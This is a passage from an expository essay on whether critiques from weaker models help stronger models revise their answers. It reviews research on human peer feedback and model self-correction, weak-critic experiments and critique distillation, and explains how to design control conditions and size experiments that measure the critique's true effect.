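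Repetition made authors more likely to act on a comment, and the effect was about as large for poor comments as for good ones. Authors acted on 143 poor comments on topics raised more than once. In 104 of these cases, another reviewer had given good advice on the same topic, so the author may have been following that advice instead. In the other 39, every comment on the topic was poor, but only two of these comments were entirely wrong. The rest mixed useful advice with harmful or useless advice. Repeated comments therefore did little damage in this class. Wu and Schunn defined repetition by topic, so two comments about weak evidence counted as a repetition even if they gave different advice or came from the same reviewer.

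An author has good reason to trust a comment that several reviewers make if they reached it separately. But six copies of one model can all repeat the same false objection, which the author could then mistake for a consensus. The organiser should therefore merge duplicate comments before the author sees them, and count all copies of one model as one overseer.

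## Giving the critique to a stronger model for revision

The organiser merges the overseers' comments and sends them to the author, who decides what to change. Research on people suggests that bad comments can do harm even when the author is free to ignore them.

### What people do with feedback

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) is a meta-analysis of 607 comparisons with 23,663 observations. On average, giving people feedback on their performance improved their later performance by 0.41 standard deviations, but in more than a third of the comparisons it made performance worse. Chance explains only part of this, because with about 39 observations per comparison and a true effect that was always 0.41, roughly one in ten comparisons would fall below zero by chance. Kluger and DeNisi also found no average difference between telling people about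 their successes and telling them about their failures, so kinder feedback would not solve the problem.

Their definition of feedback includes bare scores as well as written critiques, so the figure of one third does not measure how often a critique makes an essay worse. Research on peer feedback is more encouraging on average, but Yang and Schunn (2026) note that its benefits for learning vary greatly between studies. *The Effects of Providing and Receiving Peer Feedback on Writing Performance* (Wu and Schunn, 2021) reviews research with equally mixed results for the documents themselves. Receiving comments sometimes improved the argument, sometimes only the grammar, and in one study neither.

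Nelson and Schunn (2009), in *The nature of feedback*, studied which comments writers act on. They took 24 history essays from a university course, split the classmates' reviews into 1,073 comments, and compared each essay's two drafts to see which criticisms and suggestions had led to a change. Of the ten comment features tested, only offering a solution was significantly linked to whether the writer acted. Writers acted on 58% of comments that offered a solution and 48% of those that didn't. With ten independent tests, at least one result this strong would appear by chance about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence on its own.

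Authors acted on 69% of the comments whose problem they had understood and on 46% of the others. Agreeing with a comment made a smaller difference, which was not significant. Authors were much more likely to understand a problem if the reviewer said where it was (83% against 59%), but less likely if the reviewer explained it (62% against 79%), perhaps because novices explain things badly. But the evidence of understanding comes from remarks that authors wrote after revising, and an author who had ignored a comment may have called it unclear as an excuse.

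These students had little need to filter the comments, because two experts agreed with over 92% of them. The average rating was a lukewarm 3.22 out of 5, but an author who followed every comment would rarely have gone badly wrong. A strong author can't trust a weak overseer's comments as much, because most of the flags may be false alarms.

### Why the author must filter

Suppose an author gets a share *a* of its answers right at first. Revision then repairs a share *r* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of the right ones:

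change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − as

A model that fixes 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones when revising gains 12.5 percentage points if it starts at 50% accuracy, but loses 1.5 points if it starts at 90%. To break even at 90%, it has to fix wrong answers at nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that one round of revision by a small model, Gemma 3 4B, fixed many wrong answers to logic puzzles but also spoiled some correct ones.

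Language models can be very bad at filtering criticism. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told a chemistry model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and repaired only about 6% of its wrong ones. At the final stage of training, its accuracy was about nine points lower after it was told it was wrong than after a neutral request to review its answer. It seems to have treated the criticism as an order to change something. Telling a model only that it is wrong doesn't show it what to fix, and a chemistry problem has far more wrong answers than right ones, so a change made just to comply will usually give a wrong answer.

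Good advice is much more effective when it comes with reasons. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) describes tests in which a model saw its own earlier wrong solution and then a note with the correct answer. It switched to that answer 23% of the time after a bare note and 71% of the time when the note included a true rationale. When the researchers presented the same wrong solution as another participant's, these figures rose to 45% and 80%. Organisers might therefore get better revisions by showing a model its draft as someone else's work.

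But false reasons are also persuasive. In one version of the test, 20.5% of answers ended up wrong after a wrong note with a false rationale, compared with about 2% after a bare wrong note or no advice. So an overseer who explains every objection will get more of them accepted, whether they are correct or mistaken. This is another reason for overseers to attach evidence that the author can check.

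Making the stronger model more resistant to feedback would not help by itself, because *Feedback Friction* (2025) finds that models also resist good feedback. The study could not identify the cause, but it ruled out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning. Changing how the model sampled answers helped only modestly. The model needs to keep a correct answer when the feedback is misleading and give up a wrong one when the feedback is right, which *Wavering Oracles* (2026) calls selective updating.

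The wording of a critique can also make a model more likely to repeat an error. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models acting as agents tried a command that failed, and the command and its error message stayed in the transcript. All six models became more likely to write the same command again. They reproduced it exactly in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure, mostly because the text was there to copy. In a code-repair task, however, an error report made the models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty program. Stronger models may not have this weakness, but an overseer can avoid the risk by pointing to the faulty passage without quoting it at length.

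### Revising without a critic

To know what a weak critic adds, we need to know what a model achieves by revising alone, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. In 2023, Madaan and colleagues' Self-Refine showed that a model could sometimes improve its answers by criticising and rewriting them. Later that year, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks without outside feedback. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) explains that some revision methods rely on outside signals, such as search results or a program's output, so their gains do not show that a model can find its own mistakes.

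In 2024, Tyen and colleagues found that models were much better at correcting a reasoning error when they were told where it was. This is a good result for weak overseers, since pointing to errors is the part of the job they do best. But in that kind of test the model is given the location of a real error, and a weak overseer will often point to a correct step instead.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, showed models and people questions with their own earlier answers and had them choose whether to keep each answer. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 78.7% after review, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 94.8% to 95.3% and the average person's rose from 83% to 88%. When the task was to guess the rating that went with a film review, all five models got worse and people got better. The people were paid non-experts,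 who may have rushed their first answers and so left themselves more to fix.

Tao and colleagues argue that a model learns nothing new about its answer by reviewing it without outside information, so revising is little better than answering again. This is a bit too strong as a general rule, since a model that overlooked a word limit in the question can count the words on its second pass. Most of their models date from 2024, although they saw the same pattern in the newer GPT-5.2. Later work has trained models to correct themselves, and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that reasoning models have already deliberated before being asked to revise. The old failures are therefore a poor guide to current models. But they suggest that revising without a critique helps on some tasks and not others, so any test of a critic needs to include that condition for comparison.

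### The weak-critic experiment

Jin and colleagues ran the most direct test of a weak critic with a strong author. For each problem x, the strong model S writes an answer a, the weak model W writes a critique c, and the strong model writes a revised answer r:

a = S(x),  c = W(x, a),  r = S(x, a, c)

The experiments used two pairs of models, all small by 2026 standards. In the first pair, Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, revised its answers after critiques from Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion. This pair was tested on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. In the second pair, Qwen3-8B revised its answers to 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) after critiques from Qwen3-1.7B.

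Jin and colleagues repeated the whole process up to 16 times per problem. The table gives accuracy on the first try and the share of problems for which at least one of 16 final answers was correct.

| Benchmark | First try, no critique | First try, with critique | Any of 16, no critique | Any of 16, with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.51% | 51.99% | 83.84% | 90.40% |
| IFEval | 61.61% | 72.11% | 77.82% | 90.76% |
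| AIME | 71.67% | 75.00% | 86.67% | 90.00% |

On the first try, the gain on GPQA Diamond is about three questions out of 198. The gain on AIME is two problems (45 correct instead of 43), which could easily be luck. Only the gain on IFEval is large. The AIME result is still interesting because the critic solved only 40% of the problems itself and did no visible harm to a model that solved 72%. But these are net changes, so a gain of three questions could mean three wrong answers corrected and no right ones spoiled, or thirty corrected and twenty-seven spoiled. The second case would be much more worrying for anyone using the method on work they can't check.

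The gains over 16 tries look better, but they matter less for oversight. Sixteen random guesses on a four-option question would include the correct option 99% of the time. A critique that just makes the revising model change its answer more often will raise this score by adding variety, and an overseer with no answer key can't pick the correct answer out of the 16.

The method with critiques also uses more computing, because the strong model writes two answers each round, so eight rounds with critiques require as many of its answers as 16 without. When the number of answers is equal, the method with critiques still scores higher on GPQA Diamond (86.36% to 83.84%) and IFEval (88.05% to 77.82%), but lower on AIME (85.00% to 86.67%).

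### How much of the gain came from the critiques

Jin and colleagues compare revising after a critique with not revising at all. They don't test the strong model revising without a critique, so the gain on IFEval could come from the critique or just from a second look at the instructions.

They do vary the quality of the critiques. For each question, they picked one critique from those written for several answers and reused it for every answer to that question. When such cases existed, the "best" critique came from a case where revision had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the "worst" from a case where revision had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

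| Critique | IFEval, first try | IFEval, any of 16 | GPQA Diamond, any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 61.61% | 77.82% | 83.84% |
| Written for the answer | 72.11% | 90.76% | 90.40% |
| Best | 73.81% | 90.94% | 92.42% |
| Random | 71.29% | 88.54% | 87.37% |
| Worst | 68.29% | 87.99% | 83.33% |

On IFEval, revision with critiques chosen for doing harm still scored 68.29% on the first try, almost two-thirds of the way from the score without revision to the score with ordinary critiques. Over 16 tries, it achieved nearly four-fifths of the gain from ordinary critiques. Most likely, much of the improvement came from revising at all. Random critiques, most of which the weak model had written about a different answer, did almost as well as those written for the answer itself. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that a good critique carries over to other answers. It could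 equally mean that the critiques work as general reminders to reread the instructions, which a fixed message could provide without a critic model.

This argument also needs some caution, because the "worst" critique may not have been harmful. It wasn't if no critique for that question had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the strong model might sometimes have spoiled an answer by chance after reading a good critique. The first-try figures are also puzzling. Jin and colleagues say that with a budget of one try, they choose among the critiques from one try, so the best, random and worst critiques should be the same. Yet the IFEval scores differ by more than five points. Either they chose from a larger pool or the score varies that much when the experiment is repeated.

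Critique quality mattered more on GPQA Diamond. Over 16 tries, the strong model scored nine points higher with the best critiques than with the worst, and with the worst it scored slightly lower than it did without revision. This supports Jin and colleagues' view that misleading critiques can cancel the benefit. But they needed the correct answers to identify the misleading critiques, and an overseer doesn't have those answers when nobody can check the work.

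There seems to be no independent replication yet, but Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) ran the missing comparison with a different kind of critic in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant a fault in each of 500 good answers to hard questions, in four ways. In one example, Gemini removed the condition from a command to delete inactive accounts, so that it would delete every account. Gemini also wrote feedback on the fault. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with and without the feedback.

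| Model revising | Faults fixed without feedback | Faults fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |

Revising alone accounted for most of the stronger model's improvement, as it may have done on IFEval. Feedback still removed about two-thirds of the faults that revising alone would have left. With feedback from real users' conversations, the stronger model's rate rose from 70% to 89% and the weaker model's from 26% to 53%. Those figures are less trustworthy because a human checker's verdicts agreed only weakly with the automatic ones.

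This is good evidence that accurate feedback helps a strong author, but the critic had planted the fault and knew what it was. A weak overseer has to find the fault first, and its critique adds nothing if the author would have fixed that fault anyway. The faults that a strong author misses may also be the hardest for an overseer to see. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give some support for this. When Gemini 3 Flash compared a repaired answer with an unrepaired one, it chose correctly 87.7% of the time on questions where it could fix the fault unaided, and 72.2% where it had needed feedback. Every answer in the planted-fault test had a fault, so the test could not measure how often feedback spoils a sound answer.

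### Training the author on its critics

Jin and colleagues also tried to make the benefit permanent, so that the strong model would do better without a critic present. They call their method on-policy critique distillation. "On-policy" means that the model trains on its own current answers, and "distillation" means training one model to imitate another. In each round:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each training question.
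2. The weak model criticises each answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer with the critique in view.
4. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique meets a rubric for relevance and usefulness.
5. The strong model trains on the critiques that remain, and the next round starts with its new answers.

In step 5, the model acts as its own teacher. The teacher is a frozen copy that can see the critique, and the student is the copy in training, which can't. Both go through the original answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assign a probability to each possible next token. Training makes the student's probabilities more like the teacher's by reducing this loss:

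loss = average over kept answers of Σₜ KL(student at token t ‖ teacher at token t)

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Suppose the model is writing the bank essay and is about to write the year of a figure. The student gives "1930" a probability of 0.9 and "1931" a probability of 0.1. The teacher, which has read a critique with an instruction to check each year against its source, gives both years 0.5. The divergence is 0.37. If training moves the student to 0.6 and 0.4, it falls to 0.02. The student has become less sure of 1930, the wrong year, without seeing the critique. It gets a training signal at every token, whereas marking answers right or wrong would give it one signal per answer.

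The filter is the weak point of the method as a form of oversight. It checks whether the revised answer is correct, so training depends on reliable labels, although Jin and colleagues present their work as suited to cases where such labels are unavailable. With those labels, one could also train the model on its own correct answers without the critic, and they do not report how well that would work. The filter also doesn't require the first answer to have been wrong. If the first answer was right and the revision stays right, the critique passes the correctness check even if it had no effect, and only the rubric could then screen it out.

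For the IFEval experiment, the researchers trained the weak critic on 2,500 examples of good responses, then used it to train Phi-4. Phi-4's average accuracy rose from 61.60% to a peak of 68.74% and ended at 68.69%. This solid gain is about two-thirds of what the untrained model gained by reading a critique and revising.

For science questions, Jin and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B criticise Qwen3-4B and tested the result on 121 held-out GPQA questions. Average accuracy rose from 38.22% to a peak of 42.67% in the sixth of ten rounds, then fell to 39.26% by the end. The headline gain is the peak, which they could identify only by looking at the test scores. The highest of ten noisy scores will usually beat the starting score even if training does nothing. All ten rounds did score above the start, by an average of 2.3 points, which is a fairer estimate of the benefit. The final gain was only one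 point, or about one question in 121. They acknowledge that training was much less stable on science questions than on instructions, and suggest that weak critiques are less reliable where every step has to be right.

### Learning from weak models' mistakes

In *CritICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) use weak models differently, giving the larger model no draft to revise. They had small models attempt about 15,000 mathematics problems and kept the wrong solutions. GPT-4o-mini, rather than the small models, then labelled the type of mistake in each solution and wrote a critique. Before a larger model answers a new question, it reads up to five of these critiques, chosen to match the mistakes that models of its family tend to make.

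This raised Qwen2.5-72B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 56.3%, with five ordinary worked examples, to 59.2%. A majority vote over five answers gave 59.0%, so the main advantage over voting is that the model needs to answer only once. The improvement over the best alternative was statistically significant on one of the five benchmarks, where it was 0.8 points.

Wu and colleagues tested the source of the gain more carefully than Jin and colleagues. On four of the benchmarks, the average score was 56.8% with ordinary examples and 59.9% with the full method. When they shuffled the labels, so that the critiques no longer matched the model's likely mistakes, the average was 57.8%. About a third of the gain therefore came from including any critiques at all, and the rest from including relevant ones. Irrelevant critiques may even lower scores. In another comparison, whose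 scores match those of the smaller Qwen2.5-32B, randomly chosen critiques gave 53.1% on one benchmark, below the 55.3% from ordinary examples.

The method works because weak and strong models of the same family make similar kinds of mistakes. When Wu and colleagues ranked the types of mistake by frequency, the pooled ranking for the small Qwen models correlated at 0.91 with the ranking for the 72-billion-parameter model. Between the Qwen and Llama families, the correlation was only about 0.45. A weak model can therefore help predict where a stronger one in its family will go wrong, but it makes a poor critic because it tends to miss the same mistakes. Wu and colleagues avoided this by using problems with known answers and a critic from another family. Critiques based on a different family's mistakes still helped, though less. They raised Qwen2.5-72B's average on three benchmarks from 68.8%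 to 70.3%, while critiques based on its own family's mistakes raised it to 71.6%.

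## Testing whether the critique caused the improvement

The second draft of the bank essay may be better than the first for reasons unrelated to the student's critique. The author may have set the first draft aside and written a better essay. The format of the revision request may have brought out better work. Or the author may have read the rubric and checked the essay against it, which it could have done without the student. The second-pass gain, the improvement from first to revised output, includes all of these effects, so an experiment has to separate them from the critique's effect.

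### Splitting the gain into parts

Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, did this for systems in which one model rewrites another model's draft. They measured accuracy in four conditions:

- x₁: the first model answers the question alone.
- x₂: the second model reviews the first model's draft and gives its own best answer.
- x₃: the second model answers the question alone, without seeing a draft.
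- x₄: the second model gets the same review instructions as in x₂, but with an empty placeholder instead of the draft.

The gain then splits into three parts:

x₂ − x₁ = (x₃ − x₁) + (x₄ − x₃) + (x₂ − x₄)

The first part is the re-solving effect, which measures how much better the second model is at the task. The second is the scaffold effect, which comes from the review instructions and the placeholder. The third is the content effect, or what the real draft adds beyond the placeholder. The three parts always add up exactly to the total difference because x₃ and x₄ cancel.

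For multiple-choice questions, the placeholder was two generic reasons and an arbitrary letter. For programming problems, it was a valid program outline that did nothing. GPT-5-mini revised drafts by Gemini Flash Lite in the first pair of models, and Gemini Flash revised drafts by GPT-4o-mini in the second. The table gives their results on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,054 competitive programming problems. Some sums are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

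| | GPQA, pair 1 | GPQA, pair 2 | Code, pair 1 | Code, pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone (x₁) | 61.6% | 33.3% | 50.6% | 28.5% |
| Second model with draft (x₂) | 79.3% | 87.4% | 83.9% | 78.1% |
| Second model alone (x₃) | 76.3% | 89.9% | 61.1% | 43.1% |
| Second model with placeholder (x₄) | 74.7% | 90.4% | 87.0% | 86.0% |
| Re-solving effect | +14.6 | +56.6 | +10.5 | +14.6 |
| Scaffold effect | −1.5 | +0.5 | +25.9 | +42.9 |
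| Content effect | +4.5 | −3.0 | −3.1 | −7.9 |

On GPQA, Gemini Flash did slightly better without the draft, so the second pair's gain of 54 points is not evidence that collaboration helped. Neither content effect was statistically significant. The drafts may still have been useful, because with only 198 questions the 95% interval for the first pair runs from about 0 to 9 points.

On the programming problems, the weak drafts hurt the stronger model's results. In the second pair, Gemini Flash solved 127 problems with the placeholder that it failed with the real draft, and solved only 44 with the real draft that it failed with the placeholder. In the first pair, the harm grew from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones. Ning and colleagues suggest that the stronger model patched the weak program when it should have started again.

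The scaffold effect on these problems is surprisingly large: an empty outline doubled Gemini Flash's score. Ning and colleagues think that an outline prompts the model to complete it. But the review instructions also told the model to look for errors, and they didn't test those instructions without a placeholder, so the instructions may have caused some of the gain. Whatever the explanation, someone who compared revision only with the second model working alone would have attributed gains of 23 and 35 points to the weak drafts, when their content made the results worse.

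Ning and colleagues gave weak models' drafts to strong reviewers, so their results can't show whether weak models' critiques help strong authors. A reviewer given a weak draft can inherit its whole structure, while an author given a critique still has its own draft to work from.

They also reversed the roles, so that the weaker model rewrote the stronger one's drafts. On GPQA, this lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 72.2% in one pair of models and from 89.9% to 57.6% in the other. On the programming problems, it raised accuracy by 5 and 8 points. The GPQA result is a good reason to let the overseer comment but leave the rewriting to the stronger model.

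### The same design for critiques

When a weak model only criticises, the same strong author writes both drafts. The re-solving effect then becomes the benefit of a second attempt, which the author might have made without any critic. To test a critique, an experimenter can save one set of first drafts and have the author revise each of them in several ways:

| Condition | What the author receives | Compare with | What the difference measures |
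|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Nothing, and the first draft is final | | |
| Revision alone | A request to improve the draft | Single pass | A second attempt |
| Null critique | A message in the form of a critique that says nothing about the work | Revision alone | The critique's form |
| Criteria alone | The rubric | Revision alone | The criteria |
| Weak critique without criteria | A critique by an overseer who has no rubric | Null critique | The overseer's unaided contribution |
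| Weak critique with criteria | The rubric and a critique based on it | Criteria alone | What the overseer adds beyond the criteria |
| Expert critique | The rubric and an expert's critique | Weak critique with criteria | The benefit of a better overseer |

The author has to see the rubric in the condition that combines it with a weak critique. If only the overseer saw it, the critique might just pass on the rubric's items, and the overseer would get credit for them.

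Few studies include more than two or three of these conditions. Jin and colleagues, for example, did not test revision without a critique. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) did, and defines a critic's contribution as the system's score with a very small critic minus its score with no critic.

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) shows how much it can matter to compare feedback with retrying without it. Over ten attempts, feedback that a model wrote for itself changed its accuracy by −1.2 to +8.7 points relative to that baseline. Feedback from the best available teacher model added 9.2 to 16.6 points. The researchers chose the best teacher for each model, which inflates the result, but feedback clearly can improve on retrying alone when it contains information the model can use.

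The comparison should also account for the extra computation a critic requires. Wu and colleagues report that a plain answer to a mathematics question used about 600 input and output tokens, while a method in which the model reflects on its own answer used about 7,500, enough for a dozen plain answers. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) made a fairer comparison by giving models that act in multi-step tasks the same budget to try again without a critic. The critic's feedback still led to larger gains at every stage of training.

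### How much the criteria do by themselves

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of criteria alone. It contains 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten yes/no items. GPT-4.1 judged the responses, and a response passed only if it met every item. Models then revised their responses with no help, with the whole checklist, or with feedback on the items they had failed.

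| Share of responses that passed | First draft | Revision alone | Checklist alone | Feedback on failed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one revision | 29.5% | 30.7% | 70.7% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, four revisions | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, one revision | 4.7% | 4.8% | 45.0% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, four revisions | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |

After one revision, Gemini scored 46 points higher with feedback on failed items than with revision alone, but it scored 40 points higher with only the checklist. For Llama, the feedback was no better than the checklist. Without the checklist-only condition, researchers would have credited the judge with nearly all of this improvement.

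The judge became useful in later rounds. After four revisions, Gemini scored about 19 points higher and Llama about 21 points higher with the judge's feedback than with the checklist alone. With only the checklist, Llama levelled off after its second revision and Gemini gained just five more points after its first, perhaps because the models wrongly counted items they were failing as met. An overseer who can point out those mistakes helps in a way that the criteria alone don't.

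These figures overstate what a real overseer would add, because GPT-4.1 gave both the feedback and the final grade using the same checklist. That made the feedback very unlikely to conflict with the grade, whereas a weak overseer's verdicts often would. The checklists may also seem more useful than they are, since Lee and colleagues built most of them from reference answers, and some items may have given those answers away. When models received feedback on only half of the items, they fixed the faults they were told about but struggled with the rest, so a fault missing from the criteria will probably survive the revision.

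### What belongs in a null critique

A null critique should be similar to a real one in length and layout but contain no information about the draft. In their design contest, Luther and colleagues used the null critique to tell designers that they were on the right track, which is a judgement of the work and may discourage changes. Telling the author that the draft contains errors would also give information about it. A neutral version could ask the author to consider whether each part of the draft serves its purpose.

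It is tempting to use a real critique of some other piece of work, since its style would match perfectly. Ning and colleagues avoided the equivalent for drafts, because an answer to another question might contain useful hints. A borrowed critique can also do harm, as Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, found. They trained a model to improve flawed answers with critiques in view, and changed only the text of the critiques:

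| Critiques used in training | MATH-500 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to the answer | 55.5% | 31.7% |
| Taken from an unrelated problem | 53.3% | 18.3% |
| The same generic text every time | 54.0% | 26.7% |

On AMC23, the specific critiques appear to add 13 points when compared with a critique from an unrelated problem, but only 5 when compared with the generic text. AMC23 has just 40 problems, and this experiment tested training, not the revision of a single answer. Still, a control that harms performance makes any real critique look more helpful than it is.

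*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result. A small model trained on its own rewrites, which it made after seeing a critique and the correct answer. Its average score was 5.9 points lower when the researchers removed the critique and kept the answer, but only 1.5 points lower when they replaced both with generic feedback. The answer alone was apparently a bad control, because the model learned to state answers without the reasoning behind them.

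An experimenter can also keep a critique's content and change its form. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) does this for translation by having a separate model rewrite each critique while preserving its score, main issue and recommendation. If the revisions improve when only the form changes, the change in form caused the improvement.

Rating the critiques cannot replace these comparisons. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), a judge model gave higher ratings to critiques from larger critics, but these critiques did not reliably lead to larger improvements in the revised text. A model that receives a good critique may ignore it. In one arrangement tested in *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026), models solving mathematics problems neglected an available critique in 48.8% of cases where their first attempt was wrong.

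Comparing drafts can help explain a result. *CriticGEC* (2026), a paper on correcting Chinese grammar, converts each revision into a list of inserted, deleted and replaced characters. An experimenter could use such lists to see which changes appear only when the author has read the critique. But even if a change matches the critique, the author might have made it without reading the critique, so the revision-alone condition is still necessary.

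### An invented example

Suppose an experimenter runs all seven conditions on a large set of essays, and an expert decides whether each final draft is good enough to pass. These pass rates are invented:

| Condition | Drafts that pass |
|---|---|
| Single pass | 60% |
| Revision alone | 66% |
| Null critique | 66% |
| Weak critique without criteria | 68% |
| Criteria alone | 71% |
| Weak critique with criteria | 72% |
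| Expert critique | 80% |

The last draft scored 12 points higher than the first. Revising at all accounts for six of those points, the criteria add five, and the overseer adds one more. Someone who compared only those two drafts would credit all 12 points to the overseer and rubric together.

The overseer was worth two points without the criteria, so the criteria did not make this overseer more useful. They mostly replaced it, presumably because the author could apply the easy items without help. In general, criteria strengthen an overseer's contribution only if this quantity is positive:

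(weak critique with criteria − criteria alone) − (weak critique without criteria − null critique)

Here it is (72 − 71) − (68 − 66), or −1. If the null critique had scored differently from revision alone, the experimenter would also need to test the criteria with a null critique, so that the two halves of the comparison match.

The expert's critique scores eight points higher than the weak overseer's, so the weak overseer missed many faults. An organiser with these results should probably give the author the rubric and spend the overseer's budget on a few expert reviews, unless the one extra point comes from unusually serious faults.

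### How many tasks the test needs

A difference of one point is hard to distinguish from luck. The most efficient approach is a paired test, in which the author revises the same first drafts in both conditions. Drafts that pass in both conditions, or fail in both, say nothing about which condition is better, so the test uses only the drafts on which the conditions disagree. In McNemar's test, which Ning and colleagues used, b is the number of tasks that succeed only in the first condition and c the number that succeed only in the second. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level if:

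(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) > 3.84

Suppose 1,000 essays are each tested with the criteria alone and with the criteria plus a weak critique, and the two results differ for 100 of them. If the critique raises the pass rate by one percentage point, 55 of those essays pass only with the critique and 45 pass only without it. The formula gives 0.81, which is far from significant. Even if the one-point improvement is real, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it more than 80% of the time.

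To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, an experimenter needs roughly:

number of tasks = 7.85 × s / d²

Here d is the difference and s is the share of tasks on which the two conditions disagree, both written as fractions. When Ning and colleagues compared real weak drafts with placeholders, s was between 7% and 18%. That range gives these sample sizes:

| True difference | Conditions disagree on 7% of tasks | On 10% | On 18% |
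|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 220 | 310 | 560 |
| 2 points | 1,400 | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| 1 point | 5,500 | 7,800 | 14,100 |

An unpaired test would need about 32,000 tasks in each condition to detect the difference between 71% and 72%. Even a paired test on GPQA Diamond can reliably detect only differences of about six points if the two conditions produce different results on 10% of the questions.

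Part of the problem is that scores vary by chance between runs. Ning and colleagues swapped the models' roles, so each model answered every benchmark twice with the same plain prompt, and its two scores differed by up to 1.6 points. GPT-5-mini, for example, solved 644 programming problems on one run and 627 on the other, a larger difference than the hypothetical overseer makes. Averaging several revisions of each draft reduces this variation but can't make up for a small or unrepresentative set of tasks.

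Grading with marks can require fewer tasks than grading pass or fail because marks record smaller changes, but this is only an advantage if the marks measure substance. If the difference in marks between two revisions of the same essay has a standard deviation of 10 out of 100, detecting an average difference of one mark takes about 800 essays.

The experimenter should also choose the main comparison in advance, because seven conditions allow 21 pairwise comparisons and at least one may well look significant by chance. A non-significant difference is not enough to justify dropping the overseer, since a small experiment will usually fail to find a difference even if one exists.

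A non-inferiority test suits that decision better. The organiser decides how large a loss would be acceptable, say two points, and then checks whether the data rule out a larger one. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) used this kind of test on AI-written reviews of research papers. The revised reviews stayed within a preset limit on how many more real concerns they could omit, and major excessive criticism fell by 7.4 percentage points. In the invented example, 7,800 essays would give an interval of about 0.3 to 1.7 points for the overseer's contribution, so the organiser could conclude that the overseer helps, but by less than two points.

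### What the meta-analyses of peer assessment compared

Research on students has many controlled studies, but they mostly answer a different question. Clearing House Unterricht's *When students assess each other* (2023) summarises a 2020 meta-analysis by Double and colleagues, which combined 54 studies of peer assessment from primary school to university. The table sets its results beside those of *The impact of formative peer feedback on higher education students' academic writing*, and adds a comparison with teachers' feedback that comes from *Peer feedback on academic writing*, a thesis chapter on the same analysis. Each figure is the advantage of peer assessment in standard deviations:

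| Compared with | Double and colleagues | Academic writing |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment or feedback | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| Self-assessment | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.33 |
| Teacher's assessment or feedback | 0.27 | 0.46 (not significant) |

The first row is an imperfect test of critique against revision alone, because Double and colleagues' "no assessment" group combines students who revised their work alone with students who just had ordinary lessons. The second row comes closer to testing critique against criteria alone, because students who assess themselves often use a rubric, though some have none. Neither analysis has a separate category for a null critique or for students who revise with only a rubric.

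Double and colleagues also compared studies in which reviewers had a rubric or script with studies in which they didn't. The average effect was 0.29 with a rubric or script and 0.42 without, but the difference was not significant. Only nine studies had no rubric or script, and they differed from the others in many other ways, so this comparison can't show whether criteria helped. In nearly all the studies, students both gave and received reviews, so the averages also include any benefit students got from giving reviews.

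*The effect of self-assessment on academic performance and the role of explicitness* (2021) covers 20 studies that compared self-assessment with a control group. These studies involve different students, tasks and control groups from the studies of peer assessment, so the gap between the two averages could easily reflect those differences rather than the peer's contribution.

One trial has a much better control. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports that Meyer and colleagues had students revise a text with either feedback from GPT-3.5 or only a general instruction to revise. The feedback improved the revisions by 0.19 standard deviations, far less than the 0.91 that the academic writing analysis found when comparing feedback with no feedback. Students rated the feedback 1.19 standard deviations more useful than the instruction, so using their ratings to measure its effect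 would have greatly overstated it.

The trial had no group that revised with the criteria alone. Adding one would require little more than printing the rubric, but detecting a further difference of 0.19 between two groups would take about 435 students in each.

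## Separating better substance from better appearance

Even an experiment with the right control groups can be misleading if graders reward surface features, such as length, tone or format, which can change while the substance stays the same. The experiment may then show that the critique raised grades, although only the work's appearance improved. Ratings of the critiques themselves have the same problem, since a rubric can make a novice's critique sound like an expert's.

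### Yuan and colleagues' test of rubrics and expertise

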